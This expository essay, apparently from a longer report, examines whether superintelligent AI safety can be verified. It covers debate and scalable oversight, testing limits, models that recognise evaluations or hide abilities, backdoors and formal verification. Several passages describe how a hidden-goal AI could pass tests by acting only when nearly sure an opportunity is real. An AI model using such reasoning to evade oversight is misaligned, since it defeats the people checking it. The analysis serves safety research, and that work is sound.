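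Debate can be modeled as a game in which one player's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts the claim, and the other's is the probability that the judge rejects it. If the protocol lets an honest player win at least two-thirds of the time against any opponent, arguing for the truth has an expected payoff of at least 2/3, and arguing for a falsehood has one of at most 1/3. An AI that learns by playing against itself therefore has an incentive to argue for the correct answer, even with limited computing time. This works only if the task breaks down into steps that the judge can check correctly and that the honest AI has time to carry out. Nayebi likewise notes that debate relies on a correct and unbiased human judge.

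### A false step that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can exploit arguments that are too long to work through. In a debate in 1890, for example, a dishonest debater could have claimed that Cole's number, 2⁶⁷ − 1, is prime. Lucas had already shown that it isn't, but no one knew its factors yet. The debater could have offered an argument in about 12,000 steps. The first step would be that the number has no factor between 2 and one million, the second that it has none in the next million, and so on up to its square root, about 12.1 billion. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so if all the steps were true, the number would be prime.

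Only the 194th step is false, because its range contains the factor 193,707,721. The honest debater knows from Lucas that some step is false but can't say which one without repeating Cole's search. If the rules require the critic to name a false step, the dishonest debater will probably win, even without knowing where the false step is. Such arguments are called obfuscated. A modern computer would find this factor almost at once, but the same trick works with a number many hundreds of digits long, as long as factoring is as hard as most experts believe.

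*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the critic's role. One AI, the prover, still divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true instead of naming a false one. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that smaller claim.

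In the example, an honest estimator could give every range the same chance of containing the factor, about one in 12,000. These chances add up to one, which fits Lucas's result that a factor exists. To win, the prover would have to find a range where the estimate is clearly wrong, and it can't do that reliably unless it knows the factor. The estimator can therefore defend the truth without finding the false step, using about as much computing power as the prover.

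The repair has to assume stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. The argument about Cole's number is unstable, because lowering each estimate by only 0.01 percentage points would reduce the estimated number of factors by about 1.2, from one to below zero. Prover–estimator debate can still expose a dishonest argument of this kind, but an honest prover has to find a stable argument for a true claim. Nobody knows whether the important claims about a superintelligence's safety have stable arguments.

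The guarantee also does not ensure that the judge always learns the truth. The prover–estimator paper defines a protocol as successful if the first AI answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of the game. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, and training might not reach one. "Almost all" refers to questions drawn from a particular distribution. An AI that answered 99.99% of them correctly could meet the definition and still be wrong about a plan that leads to a catastrophe.

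### What happens as the gap widens

These theorems describe ideal players, but Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used language models to estimate how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable AI, and rated the players using Elo, the chess system that predicts results from the difference between two players' strengths. In their model, a system's rating at an oversight game depends on its general ability. The rating stays flat until general ability reaches a certain level, then rises in a straight line until the system has mastered the task, when it levels off.

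They fitted this model to four games: Debate, Wargames, Mafia (a party game about exposing players with a secret role) and Backdoor Code (which is about flaws hidden in software). They then considered chains of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step if it passes. They calculated that, for a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

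For comparison, under the usual Elo formula, a player who is 400 points weaker has a 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, chance of winning an ordinary contest. So the overseers in Wargames and Backdoor Code gained almost no advantage from being the checkers. Overseers did much better in Debate, which fits the hope that an opponent's objections help a weak judge, but oversight still failed nearly half the time.

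The percentages are estimates made by applying fitted curves to an imagined chain. They also depend on the games. A real overseer could refuse to approve anything it didn't understand, and would then presumably let fewer dangerous systems through but also reject many safe ones. Better methods might also change the curves. The results are evidence of a large gap in present methods, but they give no reason to think that the gap is permanent.

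Smaller steps between overseers make each check easier but add more checks that could fail. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds only about 90% of the time. Keeping the total chance of failure below 0.1% would require each step to fail less than about once in 10,000 attempts. Nobody has measured reliability close to this in oversight of a smarter AI.

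### Who checks the checker?

A chain of overseers has to start with something that people already trust. Yampolskiy argued in 2017 that this leads to an infinite regress. Any verifier, whether a program or a person, might make mistakes, so somebody has to verify the verifier, then the verifier's verifier, and so on. If he is right, nobody can ever be entirely certain of a verification.

The regress is only a small problem for formal proofs. However long a proof is, Lean can check it with a small program, and only that program has to be correct for the result to be reliable. People can use the same program for every proof, so each use is another chance to find a mistake in it. If three independent checkers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly accepting the same proof, the chance that all three would accept it would be one in a billion. Hardware faults and mistakes common to all three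 would make the true chance higher, but it could still be low enough for most purposes.

This works because the thing people must trust gets smaller at each step. Judgements about harm don't shrink in the same way. If somebody doubts a judge's verdict that a plan is harmless, a second judge has to consider the same plan, people and uncertain future, and may make the same mistake. Suppose three judges each err 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time, and more judges would reduce this further. But if 5% of plans would fool any judge, the error rate never falls below 5%, however many judges people add. A superintelligence trying to mislead its judges would look for those plans.

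If people turned the judgement that an AI is safe into a formal claim, a small checking program could settle whether the claim was true, but people would still have to judge whether it specified safety correctly.

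## Can testing rule out hidden dangers?

Nobody has yet expressed the safety of a general-purpose AI as a formal claim that could be verified with a proof checker, so developers mostly test their systems instead. A long series of tests without harm is evidence that a system is safe, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests and on whether the system would behave the same way outside them.

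### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system does harm with probability p each time somebody uses it. If the tests are independent and representative of real use, the chance that the system passes n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value for which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, a system that people use a million times a day could do harm 300 times a day.

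If a single failure could be a catastrophe, the bound on the failure rate has to be much lower. To keep the total chance of catastrophe below 0.1% over a billion uses, the rate must be below one in a trillion, and showing that would take three trillion tests without a failure.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this kind of argument about software that lives depend on, such as flight control, in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this standard fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

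Engineers had hoped to get around this by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version errs once in a million inputs, independently of the others, at least two will err on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions shared far more errors than independence would predict. Testers can't confirm that shared errors are rare enough, because that would take about as long as testing the whole system.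 Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

These limits depend partly on how fast people can test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 16 days. Developers can run many copies of an AI at once, and at a million tests a second, three trillion tests would take about five weeks. Someone would still have to judge whether each result was harmless. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, and faster computers don't make that any more likely.

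### Two systems with the same record

Suppose an AI with a hidden goal behaves well until it has a real opportunity to pursue that goal. An aligned AI also behaves well in every test, so the two have identical test records. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one theory and more evidence of the same kind doesn't help to choose between them.

Suppose that before any tests, people think there is a 90% chance that a system is safe, a 5% chance that it is careless and does harm in one test out of a hundred, and a 5% chance that it is waiting for an opportunity to do harm. A careless system has only a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so a clean record almost rules it out and raises the chance that the system is safe to 94.7%. A million more clean tests would leave that figure unchanged, because a safe system and a waiting one are both certain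 to pass, and the odds between them stay at 18 to 1. Tests also can't show whether 5% was a reasonable estimate for the waiting system.

The same problem arises with hidden abilities. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), behavioural tests show that a system can do at least as much as it did, but they set no upper limit on its abilities unless it cooperates, as with the chess player who may be losing on purpose. A system that notices every distinction its evaluator notices can imitate a weaker system perfectly, but one that misses some of them can give itself away under exhaustive questioning. Testing a perfect imitator harder won't expose it, though a more perceptive evaluator might. A superintelligence would probably notice distinctions that its evaluator misses.

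### Does evidence ever settle which rule a model has learned?

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that the problem is insoluble. The article summarises a proof he had published in *AI & Society*. He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and to lie after that. Every observation before that date fits both rules equally well. The date has now passed, but the argument works with any later date, so infinitely many harmful rules always fit the evidence so far. Arvan concludes that safety tests can give only an illusion of safety, and that people would find out which rule a model had learned when it was too late.

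The first half of this argument is correct, but it applies to everything people know from experience. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a forum discussion of the same argument, gives the example of gravity. All observations so far are consistent with gravity stopping next year, but nobody worries about it. The person who started the discussion replied that people can prefer simple explanations of nature, but not of language models, because training can have complex effects that nobody intended.

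That reply has some merit, but it applies to some of the rules on Arvan's list more than others. A network that changes its behaviour on an arbitrary date has to represent the date and check it, and training normally doesn't reward that. But if training penalises only the misbehaviour that people notice, it may favour a network that behaves well only when people are watching. So the rules that deserve attention are the ones that training could reward, which are far fewer than the ones that fit the data.

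The fact that harmful rules outnumber harmless ones also doesn't show that a harmful rule is likely. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises a related inference, that AIs will probably scheme against people because a schemer could have so many different goals. Its counterexample is a network that sorts inputs into two categories. Many settings of the network's weights would get nearly all the training examples right but less than 53% of new ones, which is little better than guessing. Training nevertheless produced a setting that got 98.5% of the new examples right. This shows that counting possibilities is a poor way to predict what training produces. It doesn't show that training avoids schemers, since a schemer would also do well on new examples of the same kind.

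Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that engineers don't rely on tests alone. In 1994, Intel recalled a processor that made mistakes in division, at a cost of $475 million. Nobody could test every pair of numbers in a lifetime, so Intel turned to formal verification to keep such errors out of its later designs. Arvan's argument seems to imply that even a division circuit can never be trusted, because infinitely many faulty rules for division fit any finite set of correct answers. The engineers avoided this problem because they had the circuit's design as well as its answers.

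Arvan extends his argument to research on the internals of models, saying that researchers can observe a network in only a tiny fraction of possible situations. But a network's weights, together with the program that runs them, determine its output for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Working out what they imply may be impossibly slow, as the results on computing time suggest, but that is a different problem from having evidence that fits several rules equally well. Arvan has a stronger point when he warns that a model may learn something harmful later, but like Yampolskiy's point about systems that rewrite themselves, this doesn't apply if developers keep the weights fixed.

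### Agarwal's trilemma

Some limits on testing can be proved mathematically. Ayushi Agarwal (2026) argues in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never approves an unsafe system, a complete one never rejects a safe system, and a tractable one finishes in polynomial time. Any two of these are possible together. For example, a verifier that rejects everything is sound and tractable, but it is useless because it also rejects every safe system.

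Part of the proof relies on how hard it is to verify networks exactly. The other part is about queries, and Agarwal illustrates it with systems that have a single parameter, a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose such a system acts on any confidence score at or above its threshold, and is safe if it never acts on a score of 0.05 or less. The system is then safe with a threshold of 0.06 but not with one of 0.04.

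Suppose a verifier tests the scores 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Both systems act on every test. They differ only on scores from 0.04 up to 0.06, and no test falls in that range. A sound verifier must therefore reject both, including the safe one. It must also reject every other system with a threshold between 0.05 and 0.1, a range that covers 5% of all possible thresholds.

In general, n queries divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, and at least one gap has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. If somebody puts the boundary between safe and unsafe in the middle of that gap, the verifier misses safe systems that make up at least

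1/(2(n + 1))

of all the thresholds. With nine queries that is the 5% above, and with 10,000 it is about 0.005%. It never reaches zero, so the verifier is never complete.

The result depends on the boundary being chosen after the queries. A verifier who knows the boundary is 0.05 can test the score 0.05. The system with the threshold of 0.04 acts, the one with 0.06 doesn't, and the same query gives the right verdict for every other threshold. Even without knowing the boundary, a verifier who can choose each query after seeing the previous answer can keep halving the range, and ten queries will locate the threshold to within 1/1,024. A verifier who can read the parameter needs no queries.

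These shortcuts work because the verifier knows that the system has a threshold. If the system could do anything on any input, it could pass every test and still misbehave on a single untested score. So the theorem limits a verifier who sees only outputs and knows nothing about how the system produces them, but not one who knows the specification and the design.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a small network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units. The network was supposed to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Interval bound propagation, a fast, sound method that calculates a guaranteed range for the output one layer at a time, certified 49% of this region. It left 64% or more undecided. An exact check of the whole region would have been easy, because 32 units divide a plane into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each piece. The trained network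 also got only 95% of the points on a test grid right, so it may not have had the property, in which case the method was right not to certify it. The experiment shows the weakness of one fast method on one network and is little evidence of what other methods could do.

Gumbau Mezquita claims that the trilemma holds even if people limit the inputs to a finite set, because exact verification can still be at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. But the trilemma allows a sound verifier that fails to approve some safe systems, and such a verifier could still approve a safe superintelligence.

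Agarwal cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content. The figure was accurate for the company's own test prompts, but it didn't guarantee how GPT-4 would respond to other prompts.

### Do models recognise tests?

A system that is waiting for a real opportunity to do harm can pass every test only if it can tell tests from real opportunities. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked twelve language models to read records of AI systems at work and estimate how likely each record was to come from a test. When a record from a test was paired with one from real use, four open-source models gave the test record the higher probability about 78% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The leading commercial models also did much better than chance. On some sets of tests, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave an average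 probability above 83% that the records came from tests.

These models had been asked to look for signs of a test. A model doing ordinary work might not notice such signs, or might notice them and behave no differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between recognising a test and changing behaviour in open models, though it examined the behaviour change closely in just one of them.

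*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on whether models behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, working with OpenAI and Apollo Research, edited the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Adding or removing remarks about being in a test changed how often the model acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues tried something similar in 2026 on reasoning models with public weights and found at most small effects on the answers.

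Companies report on this problem in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its test results. For their 2026 cards, Anthropic and OpenAI typically used another language model to search the new model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low count of such remarks is weak evidence that the model was unaware.

Test results are harder to interpret when a model often remarks that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case, documented by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model had remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what models say about themselves, acknowledges that some leading models almost never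 misbehaved in its tests but may have recognised them as tests.

This evidence shows that testers can no longer assume that behaviour in tests is representative of behaviour elsewhere, and the 3/n bound depends on that assumption. It does not show that current models are waiting for an opportunity to do harm.

Testers can still catch a dangerous system if it sometimes mistakes a test for a real opportunity to do harm. If a system waiting for such an opportunity makes this mistake in one test in a hundred, and does harm each time, testers have about a 95% chance of catching it within 300 tests. The system could reduce its risk of being caught by acting only when it was almost certain that an opportunity was real. It would then miss some real opportunities, but a superintelligence with plenty of time might accept that.

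Testers can also make tests harder to recognize. If they replay copies of real requests and nothing else differs, the system has no information that would reveal the test, much as the scrambled graph gave the prover no information about the coin. This works for situations that arise often, but it can't work for a first real chance to take control from people, because there is no recording of one, and arranging one for a test leads to the dilemma that Cohen and colleagues describe.

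### What access to the inside could change

Part of the limit is permanent for a verifier who sees only a system's outputs. No number of tests can distinguish a safe system from one that waits, without making mistakes, for an opportunity that testers can't safely reproduce. Better tests can reduce the number of situations where this is true, but can't eliminate them.

Two systems with the same test record can look different to someone who can inspect their internals. A program set to change its behavior on a certain date contains that date, and if a network behaves differently in tests than in use, its weights must somehow produce the difference. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network from its internals, may or may not learn to find the cause, but the arguments about tests don't rule this out.

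In an early version of his paper, Agarwal claimed that internals are ambiguous too. Swapping two units in a layer of a network, along with their connections, reorders the internal numbers but leaves every output unchanged. Agarwal assumed that two networks with identical outputs could still differ in alignment. They might if alignment means having the right motives, but two networks that respond identically to every possible input do the same amount of harm, so a verifier concerned with safety doesn't need to tell them apart. The later version relies instead on the two barriers described above.

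Access can also improve the tests themselves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues found in 2025 that changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works, could weaken its reaction to being tested and make its outputs more like those in normal use. *What Lies Beyond Perception* predicts that adding random noise to the weights of a model that conceals an ability should make it return to its unconcealed answers. Methods like these need careful checking too, because a tool that seems to detect awareness of tests may be responding to the format of the prompt.

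Even complete access might not be enough if somebody designed the system to resist inspection, as with the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described. An examiner could have all the information needed to find the danger but be unable to find it in time.

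## Can an AI be designed so that its safety can be proved?

Developers can choose to build only systems that people can prove safe. The theorems about verifying arbitrary programs don't rule this out. The strategy could still fail to produce a safe superintelligence, either because the systems people can build this way are too limited or because the proof stops applying once the system changes itself.

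### The seL4 kernel

The best-known precedent is seL4, a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and decides what other programs may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do what a formal specification requires. The proof checker Isabelle confirmed the steps. The proof rules out whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of the memory reserved for some data, and holds whatever programs the kernel runs.

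The team designed the kernel so that it could be proved correct. They avoided features of C that are hard to reason about and limited the points at which the hardware could interrupt the kernel. Even so, the proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years and proving it correct took about twenty, although nearly half of that went into tools that later projects could reuse. At the same rate, proving a million lines of code correct would take some 2,300 person-years.

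The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Later work removed the need to assume this of the compiler for some processors, but the hardware must still be assumed correct. The hardware assumption matters because, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out, attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads one row of cells can flip bits in the next row, and so change data that the kernel correctly forbids it to write to.

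The proof has still been useful in practice. In 2015, hackers working for the US defence research agency DARPA tested an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. They started with full control of one part of its computer and couldn't break into the rest. But a kernel is small, and its designers knew exactly what it was supposed to do.

### Building from parts that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the same strategy to AI. They accept that Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that works for every possible AI. They propose starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. People could build an unlimited number of different systems this way, and each would have the property because of how it was built.

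Proving that each part of a system has a property is more useful when the property carries over to the whole. If two programs always halt, running one after the other always halts too. Harmlessness carries over less reliably. For example, adding either acid or bleach to a tank may be harmless, but adding both is dangerous.

Melo and colleagues focus on halting because it makes other properties decidable. They assume people have a judge function, a program that reads an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If an AI always halts and its input is always L bits long, a verifier can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each output. There are usually far too many inputs for this, so Melo and colleagues prefer a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default.

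A language model can meet the halting requirement easily, since each token takes a fixed amount of computation and developers can cap the number of tokens. But an agent runs a model in a loop, often feeding each output back in, and the loop might never end. The judge may also have approved each output separately without considering what they do together. To guarantee halting, Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving it a goal of the form

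U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that keeps growing with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter seems much the better idea. A growing cost gives the agent a reason to stop, but proving that the agent will act on that reason is another verification problem.

Melo and colleagues say that halting doesn't make an AI safe. An agent that must stop after an hour could do irreversible harm in that hour, or start another program that has no such limit. The hardest part is building the judge, a program that can recognise every harmful output. The paper assumes that one exists, but anyone who had it would already have solved most of the problem.

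### Machines that refuse to run unproved code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using proofs to govern the machines as well as the software. It relies on proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program arrives with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The program can come from an untrusted AI, because even a superintelligence can't produce a valid proof of something false, as long as the axioms are true.

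In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it, and releases it from drones. Under their proposal, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each operate only with a proof of safety, so the group would have to defeat every check.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the proved software to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose workings look too messy for proofs. A network would learn how to do a task, and other tools would turn what it had learned into code. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk for FAR.AI, Tegmark describes a small success in which an automated tool extracted a network's method for adding numbers as a Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones that were not in the network's training data. But people already knew a short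 method for addition. Nobody knows whether a language model's ability to write a persuasive letter can be reduced to code whose properties can be proved.

The specification may also permit more than people intend. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But an intruder who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials.

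### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a broad family of approaches that includes Tegmark and Omohundro's. All of them have three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain the description is.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing how well the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

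A verifier can prove things about an AI's outputs, such as the speed a car's computer requests, without a world model. It needs a world model to prove things about outcomes, such as whether the car hits anyone. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier can check the actions the AI proposes.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Ad hoc testing is level 1. A level 9 verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and a level 10 verifier does so with a proof short enough for people to read. A world model that is a trained black box is level 1, while one proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics is level 4. A single system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a rougher one of society.

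The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and there is a proof that the system is safe for n steps if the model is right. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99% for 10,000 steps but only 37% for a million. The proof doesn't supply ε, which has to come from experience with the model, so the difficulty of showing extreme reliability by testing applies here too.

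Some critics say the world is too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues give the good reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because a superintelligence could have a model good enough for one harmful plan even if nobody had a model good enough to rule out all of them.

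People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe for every action in the set. For a car, the set could include every way a pedestrian might move at up to running speed. For a system that gives advice, nobody knows how to choose the set. If it includes everything a person could physically do after reading a message, almost any message could lead to disaster, and the verifier would have to reject almost every message. Choosing a smaller set would require a theory of what people can be persuaded to do, which nobody has.

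### Dickson's objections

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody will soon get strong guarantees about how an AI behaves in the physical world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that certain bugs wouldn't make the lander's software fail, but they had no proof that the lander would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

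Many of the feared harms involve biology. Dickson says that somebody would have to simulate a new virus in a human body for years to be certain what it would do. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise says in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk for FAR.AI, that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson adds that even a correct proof about a DNA synthesiser applies only to the machine it describes. The buyer would still have to check that their machine has the same circuits and no hidden additions.

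One reader objected that Dickson was attacking a broader claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. Dalrymple's group had given the example of a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which requires a list of DNA sequences but no simulated bodies. The objection is fair, and such a machine would be useful. But it would protect people only from the pathogens on the list, and a superintelligence might design a new one.

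In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro defended designing systems to be verifiable and argued that physicists already have a complete formal account of everything in ordinary experience. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns instead that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to this concern by suggesting that the specification can require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. The comments on *Limitations* also raised a more practical problem, which is that even if the basic laws are complete, people can't calculate most everyday events from them. One commenter doubted that anyone who knew only quantum theory could predict how water freezes under pressure.

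Another commenter gave an example of how hard it is to specify harm, even when no physics is involved. Suppose that a program must not damage other computers, and that a server somewhere on the internet runs an old database with an undiscovered bug, which a particular series of ordinary requests triggers. To prove that the program will never trigger such a bug, people would need to know about every one on every machine the program can reach. A specification that forbids all contact with other machines would solve this, but it would make the program much less useful.

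Omohundro answered that he had the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure, such as computers, cryptography and the chips that AI runs on, from attacks by AI. A critic pointed out that an AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this problem was potentially huge, and said that his long-term designs require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure. This would require worldwide controls on hardware, much like those needed for a prohibition.

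Both men's expectations about AI and proofs look reasonable two years later. Omohundro cited experts who thought that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof, which is about 85 times as long as seL4's, suggests that they were, if anything, too cautious. The labour required for a proof like seL4's is therefore probably a much smaller obstacle now. Dickson had also expected AI to help with proofs, but much less with modelling the world or specifying harm. The programmes have made far less progress on those two tasks. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when he wrote the paper, has funded research on all three components, but nobody has a world model or a specification adequate for a superintelligence.

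### Löb's theorem

If people managed to prove a system safe and it then rewrote itself, the proof would be about a program that no longer existed.

In 2013, Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. The agent could replace itself with a faster successor that has the same rule and the same T. This should be an easy decision, because the successor's standards are identical. The agent can prove that the successor will act only on proofs in T. To conclude that those actions will be safe, it must also prove that any action T proves safe really is safe.

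Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, prevents the agent from proving this in T. The theorem applies to any formal system T that is strong enough for arithmetic. If T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then T can already prove φ. T therefore cannot prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, except for statements it can already prove.

The theorem follows from another result of Gödel's, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

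1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T cannot cause a contradiction. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent.
5. So T and "φ is false" contradict each other, which means that T proves φ.

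In the agent's case, φ might be "the successor's 17th action is safe". The agent can trust the successor's proof of this only if T already proves that action safe. To approve the successor, the agent would have to work through every action the successor might take, which would leave little reason to build it.

### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a slightly weaker system. Let T₀ be an ordinary system, let T₁ be T₀ with the extra axiom that T₀'s proofs are trustworthy, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, but after 100 replacements the agent is using T₀ and can't approve another in this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found this unsatisfactory because they wanted an agent that could keep improving indefinitely. The limit needn't matter much in practice, since an agent that replaced itself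 every second for a thousand years would need about 32 billion levels, and a short formula can define them all. People would have to trust the strongest system at the start, but anyone with good reasons to trust T₀ would probably trust that system too.

Complete self-trust would also cause a problem, because an agent could put off a task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button, but can do it on any day. If it fully trusted its own reasoning, it could prove each day that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, so it would keep leaving the job until the next day and never press the button.

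Other researchers replaced certainty with probability. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that a system can hold consistent beliefs about its own probabilities if it allows for a tiny error in them. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that gradually learns to trust its own later estimates of mathematical claims. But the algorithm's guarantees apply only in the long run, and it is far too slow to use.

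For many safety properties, nobody has to trust the successor's reasoning. If the last step of the successor's program limits a car's speed to 50, the agent can prove that the limit holds even if everything the successor believes is false. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only when the successor's proofs are the reason for thinking it safe. People can also use a stronger system than T if they approve each replacement themselves.

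The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is the best-known design for a program that rewrites itself only after finding a proof. One part works on its tasks, while another searches for proofs about the program itself, starting from axioms that describe its code, hardware, surroundings and goal. When the search finds a proof that a rewrite would achieve more of the goal than continuing to search, the machine makes that rewrite, which can alter the search itself.

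The proof shows that a change helps with the stated goal, so it protects people only if the goal includes their safety. The proof also relies on the axioms about the surroundings, which amount to a world model. And if a rewrite is useful only because the new version's proofs will be correct, the machine faces Löb's obstacle too. The greatest practical difficulty is finding any such proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers in Canada and Japan built in 2025, doesn't look for them. It changes its own code, tests the result on programming tasks and keeps what works. It improved its score on one set of tasks from 20% to 50%, but no version was proved safe.

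### Can an algorithm tell whether safety will survive?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that self-modification defeats verification in general. He replies to Melo and colleagues that checking one finite system isn't enough, because a self-modifying AI may turn into one that nobody has checked. The guarantee would therefore have to cover all finite configurations, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can provide that. This is a good argument against checking a system once and then letting it change freely, but it doesn't apply if people check each new configuration before the system adopts it.

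His second theorem is about the changes themselves. It treats self-modification as a fixed rule that turns any program into its next version. A program keeps its safety status under the rule if it is safe both before and after the change, or unsafe both before and after. Suppose that some programs keep their status and others don't, and that what the next version does depends only on what the current version does, not on how it is written. Then keeping its status is a non-trivial property of what a program computes, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program.

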